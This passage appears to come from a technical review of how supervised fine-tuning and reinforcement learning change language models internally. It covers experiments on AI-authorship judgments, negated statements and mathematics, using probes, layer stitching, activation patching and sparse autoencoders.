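In November 2026, Laubrock tested these predictions on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters (Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5) and their post-trained versions. The models read German texts and judged whether a human or an AI had written them. This task has a known answer for every text and doesn't require the models to recall facts.

For each text, Laubrock computed $\log P(\text{AI})-\log P(\text{human})$ from the probabilities of the two answers, so a high score means that the model leans towards "AI". A measure from psychology, $d'$ ("d-prime"), then describes how well the scores tell the two classes apart:

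$$d'=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

Here $A$ is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Guessing gives $A=50\%$ and $d'=0$. A $d'$ of 1 corresponds to $A=76\%$, and a $d'$ of 2 to $A=92\%$. If $d'$ is negative, human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts. A general bias towards answering "human" lowers every score equally, so it can't make $d'$ negative.

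The table compares the models' answers with linear probes at two thirds of the network's depth and with a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs.

| Texts | Number | Word frequencies | Probes (median) | Answers, base models | Answers, final models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' chat messages and AI imitations, cut to 25 words | 300 | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
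| Segments of local newspaper articles | 103 | Near the maximum | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Summaries of textbook chapters | 238 | Near the maximum | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The word-frequency classifier, which uses no language model, matched or beat the probes. So the probes show only that the models keep information about wording, not that they have a concept of AI authorship. In Gemma 3 and Qwen3, a probe trained on the newspaper texts ranked the chat messages the wrong way round.

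The models used this information poorly in their answers, and post-training usually made the answers worse. With identical prompts, $d'$ fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and text type. The average change was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that starts at chance, a fall of 0.34 would lower $A$ from 50% to about 40%. The average change over three wordings of the prompt was similar, at −0.29, but $d'$ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 combinations. The effect would be hard to notice in ordinary use, because in 23 of 36 cases the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. $d'$ therefore mostly reflects small differences in how strongly the model preferred that answer.

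Where developers had released intermediate checkpoints, most of the decline happened during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, $d'$ fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus, and later training stages changed it little. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt helped most models, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models in all five comparisons. The decline therefore isn't explained by a mistaken idea of AI writing that examples can correct.

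Post-training also changed how the models used a fact stated in the prompt. Laubrock's prompts stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would raise every score by $\ln 16\approx2.77$ when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. The base models raised their scores by 0.06 to 0.51 times that amount, and five of the six post-trained models by 1.3 to 3.9 times. Part of this difference arises because the post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general.

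Other researchers can't repeat the authorship tests on the same texts. The newspaper texts are confidential, the students have not given permission to publish their messages, and the textbook summaries are under copyright. Laubrock released the code and tables of results, but not the models' outputs for individual texts.

### Joining two checkpoints

OLMo 2 and Apertus have public SFT checkpoints and show a clear decline, so Laubrock used them to find out where in the network it arises. The first method was stitching:

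1. Take the embedding and the first $\ell$ layers from one checkpoint.
2. Pass their output, unchanged, to the remaining layers of the other checkpoint, which also supplies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.
3. Ask the hybrid the same questions and calculate $d'$.
4. Repeat with other values of $\ell$, and with the two checkpoints in opposite roles.

This works without an adapter because both checkpoints come from the same pre-trained weights. These are some of the results on the textbook summaries, for models with 32 layers:

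| Model | Lower layers | Upper layers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Apertus | SFT | SFT | −0.04 |
| Apertus | First 8 from base | SFT | 0.59 |
| Apertus | First 8 from SFT | Base | −0.50 |
| Apertus | First 1 from SFT | Base | 0.73 |
| OLMo 2 | Base | Base | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 | SFT | SFT | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2 | First 16 from base | SFT | −0.01 |
| OLMo 2 | First 6 from SFT | Base | −0.48 |

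Replacing eight early layers of the Apertus base model with those from the SFT model was enough to abolish its ability to tell the texts apart, even though the other 24 layers still came from the base model. SFT therefore affected more than the final steps before the answer; otherwise, the upper layers would have determined the score. This is compatible with larger hidden-state changes near the output, because small early differences can accumulate through the layers.

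But three of the Apertus hybrids in the table score outside the range between their two parents' scores. SFT lowered $d'$ by 0.47, while swapping in the SFT model's first eight layers lowered it by 0.93, so about half of that drop does not occur in the real SFT model. Overall, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 OLMo 2 hybrids scored reliably outside their parents' range.

As a control, Laubrock repeated the stitching with the same checkpoints on a task that SFT had hardly affected, judging whether factual statements are true. Only one of 28 hybrids was reliably outside the range. But the models scored well above chance on that task and close to chance on the textbook summaries, and near chance a small disturbance can easily reorder the texts. The result was also less clear for the chat messages, where early base layers removed most of SFT's effect but the first eight SFT layers didn't reproduce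 it in either model. The stitching results therefore suggest that the early layers contribute to the difference, but don't show that they compute all of it.

### Swapping parts of the prompt

Stitching replaces the hidden states at every token position. To find out which positions matter, Laubrock used activation patching between two checkpoints that read the same prompt, rather than between two prompts. This replaces the recipient checkpoint's hidden states after a chosen layer with the other checkpoint's, but only at some positions. The prompt contains an instruction, the text, a question and a cue for the answer, in that order.

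The table gives $d'$ on the textbook summaries for swaps after layer 16. For OLMo 2, the middle column gives the range over all the layers tested.

| Recipient | No swap | Text swapped | Question and cue swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Apertus SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |
| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 |

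Replacing the hidden states within the text made almost no difference, while replacing those at positions after the text transferred the whole effect of SFT. This fits the stitching result if SFT changed how the early layers move information about the text to those later positions.

In the lower half of the network, the text's hidden states still carried none of the difference in OLMo 2, but in Apertus they carried roughly a quarter to a half of it at many layers up to layer 12. The instruction before the text carried some of the difference in both models. It already mentions the human and AI alternatives, so a model could start processing the text differently before it reaches the question.

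Finding no effect at layer 16 also doesn't show that the text's hidden states never matter. The recipient's question and cue have already drawn on its own version of the text for 16 layers, so a swap at that point can change only what they draw from the text afterwards.

Reused probes gave similar results. Applying a probe from one checkpoint to the other lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 at the text positions, averaged over models, but by 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position in the upper third of the network. Many of the text probes were already at the maximum score, which could hide a moderate loss. The chat messages are a better test because their probes scored lower, and their largest loss was 0.16.

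However, after post-training, new probes at the last position also scored lower on at least one type of text in four of the six families, by as much as 0.90. Probes could still read the information about as well from the text's positions, but less well from the last position, where the model forms its answer.

### Negated statements

Laubrock added a task that other researchers can rerun because its data are public. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", grouped into 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. The highest possible $d'$ is 4.54. Post-training mostly improved the answers on this task.

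| Model | Answers, base | Answers after SFT | Answers, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |

The Gemma base models are a weaker case, since they gave the two answer words a combined probability of only a quarter or less.

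Probes scored at least 4.31 on every base and final model. Laubrock concludes that all the models had already combined the fact with the negation, and that post-training fixed how some of them used the result. The probe scores are weak evidence for this because every statement in the set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city and country don't match. A probe can get every statement right by detecting a match and reversing the answer, even if the model has ignored the "not".

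Another of Laubrock's results suggests that this happened in the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models. A probe trained on statements without "not" ranked the negated ones the wrong way round, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After SFT, the same kind of probe scored 0.69 and 3.05. So SFT may have changed what the hidden states represent, not only how the model uses them. Training a single linear probe on a mixture of negated and ordinary statements would test this, since detecting a match would no longer be enough to classify both kinds correctly.

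Stitching placed most of the repair in layers 9 to 16. Patching then showed that in OLMo 2, it appeared first in the hidden states of the statement itself. The table gives the share of the repair that the base model gained from the SFT model's hidden states:

| Layer | Statement swapped | Positions after the statement swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 36% |
| 12 | 82% | 37% |
| 14 | 67% | 52% |
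| 16 | 33% | 97% |

The base model's upper layers could use the SFT model's layer-12 representation of the statement. The result was similar when the statement came before the question, so the change doesn't depend on the question coming first. This is good evidence that SFT changed how OLMo 2 represents negated statements.

In the other three models that Laubrock traced, the statement's hidden states transferred at most 19% to 45% of the repair to the base model, depending on the model. In all four, the hidden states at positions after the statement transferred nearly all of the repair from about the middle of the network onwards.

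### Training that repairs or damages an answer

The SFT data may explain why authorship judgments got worse and judgments of negated statements got better. Laubrock searched the mixture used for OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether a text came from an AI. The search looked for set patterns, so it may have missed requests with unusual wording.

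Laubrock tested the effect of the data directly by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 news texts labelled as human or AI. With correct labels instead of random ones, $d'$ rose from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from 0.03 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell from −0.21 to −0.58 on the chat messages.

Probes at the text positions transferred between the base and fine-tuned models with almost no loss. The fine-tuned model's answers on the chat messages also correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe that Laubrock had trained on news texts in the base model. After training on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. This is the study's best evidence that fine-tuning changed how the model used what it already represented. A few labels made the answers follow a signal already present in the base model, including on texts where that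 signal indicated the wrong answer.

However, fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone didn't reproduce the decline that OLMo 2's official SFT had caused. The new run used LoRA and about 2% of the original conversations, so the cause of the decline remains unknown.

### Reinforcement learning and answer format

Reinforcement learning can also raise scores by making existing abilities easier to see. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of RL on mathematics. They introduced Fixed-SAE Track, which trains one sparse autoencoder per layer on hidden states from all 13 checkpoints. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint would make it hard to follow one feature over time, because each would number its features differently. A feature's drift is its average activation at the end of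 training minus its average at the start.

The largest drift was 0.013 at layer 6, 0.032 at layer 24 and 0.060 at layer 27. Most features that grew stronger respond to the formatting and layout of a solution, such as paragraph breaks, the marks around formulas and the start of a new step. Features that weakened respond more to the things and units in the problem.

The autoencoder did not capture about 52% of the variance in the hidden states, so it could have missed other changes. The study also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it can't show how RL changes a purely pre-trained one.

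Du and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect of RL by steering the original model. They added the directions of the strengthened features to its hidden states at layer 27.

| Model | Correct in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

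Steering at the best of four strengths matched the short RL run, but adding random directions did not. Du and colleagues report that steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain, although it does slightly better than RL in these figures. Most of the gain came from putting answers where the grading program could find them. When correct answers in any format are counted, accuracy rose by only 3.3 percentage points, which is well within chance on what appears to be a 120-question test.

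After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy counting correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% before RL. This suggests that longer training also improved reasoning. With 120 questions, the difference would be about 1.8 standard errors if the two samples were independent.

In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled the original model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. On these problems, RL raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce. But with only 29 problems tested, the original model could be unable to solve as many as about 10% of such problems, and the share could be higher for harder ones.

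Prompting improved accuracy almost as much as RL on easy problems, but much less on hard ones. On the school problems, a few worked examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with RL. On the harder MATH-500 test, examples raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

RL also strengthened some features that affect more than formatting. When Du and colleagues removed features linked to arithmetic from an RL model, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 35.8% to 24.2%. Removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. But forcing the arithmetic features to be active in the original model recovered only 6 of the roughly 34 points gained through RL, so RL did more than amplify a fixed signal.

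In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) also found small, local changes after RL. They measured the average direction of the hidden states for each of many concepts. In a model trained to answer questions about images, these directions rotated by about 13 degrees in the last layer and hardly at all in earlier layers. In a language model trained on mathematics, most concepts hardly changed at any layer. But that model's accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so there was little learning for the method to detect.

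### Better access to facts

RL may also help a model recall facts it already stores. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) compared how further training changes a model's internal representations of questions and statements. They used 100 pairs, each with a question about what a medical procedure code means and a statement that gives the answer. For each question and statement, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's hidden state at the last token and those of later versions.

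The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B had an average similarity of 0.966 for questions and 0.976 for statements. A version trained on another model's written reasoning averaged 0.808 for questions and 0.892 for statements. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further training mainly changes how models process questions and leaves their factual knowledge intact.

The difference for the instruction-tuned model is small, with angles of about 15 and 13 degrees. Also, the model is about to answer at the end of a question, whereas at the end of a statement it has just read a complete claim. A change in answering style could therefore affect questions more, even if it had nothing to do with facts. Cosine similarity also can't show whether the statements' hidden states kept the factual information.

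A training experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They collected facts that Qwen3-8B had failed to recall in three attempts, trained the model on those that seemed to be missing from its pre-training data, and tested it on others that appeared there often. Reinforcement learning raised recall of the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.96%. The test facts were not in the training set, so the model must have learned to recall or guess better.

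The reward method mattered little. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers reached 9.62% when the model produced new answers throughout training, but only 2.40% when it produced them once at the start.

### New features after SFT and RL

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for new features with crosscoders. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns one shared set of features for several models. Each feature $k$ has a separate output vector for each model, $w_k^{\text{base}}$ and $w_k^{\text{new}}$, which gives a measure of how specific the feature is to the further-trained one:

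$$s_k=\frac{\|w_k^{\text{new}}\|_1}{\|w_k^{\text{base}}\|_1+\|w_k^{\text{new}}\|_1}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A feature scores 0.5 if both models share it equally and 1 if only the new model has it.

Shi and colleagues trained copies of the same base models on the same mathematics dataset with SFT and with RL. Most features stayed near 0.5 in both cases, but SFT produced many above 0.8, some close to 1, and RL produced few. SFT also weakened or removed more of the base model's features than RL did. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy on a science test fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after SFT and rose to 89.5% after RL.

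This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because SFT trained the model on another model's reasoning, while RL trained it on its own answers. Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest that this difference in data has a large effect on how much a network changes. The penalty that keeps crosscoder features sparse can also make a shared feature look specific to one model.

Shi and colleagues then identified features that were more active in the RL model than in the base model on questions that only the RL model answered correctly. They kept those that appeared across five tests outside mathematics, which left 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Making them strongly active in the base models let those models answer 13% to 56% correctly.

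The selection of questions exaggerates both effects, because the RL models start at 100% on them and the base models at 0%. Any disturbance that changes answers can only lower the first score and raise the second. Most of the questions have four or five options, so random guessing would give the base models 20% to 25%. The larger gains are harder to explain this way and suggest that the base models already had some of the necessary knowledge. Making an equally strong change to random features would show how much of the effect is specific to the features chosen.

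### Where "superficial" misleads

Calling a change "superficial" can mean that it is easy to produce, lies near the output or has little effect. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026, conference version) tries to make the hypothesis more precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance. It restates the hypothesis as the claim that pre-trained models greatly reduce this length for many tasks.

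In this sense, the hypothesis is well supported. A thousand examples can produce a capable assistant, and a few worked examples in a prompt can achieve most of what RL achieves on school mathematics. But a short program can change any layer and have large effects. In Laubrock's experiment, fewer than 2,000 labels raised a model's performance on new news texts from near chance to a $d'$ of 4.28.

The formatting features that RL strengthened are near the output, but the SFT effects that Laubrock traced are not. The authorship effect involved weights in the early layers, and the repair of negated statements involved the middle layers.

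The idea that further training adds no new content holds best for information a model can already read from the text and problems it can sometimes solve. It holds less well for OLMo 2's new representation of negated statements and for facts implanted through training documents.

Further training can matter a great deal to users even when it doesn't change what a model represents. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of four already has the ability in some sense, but someone who asks it once will usually get a wrong answer.
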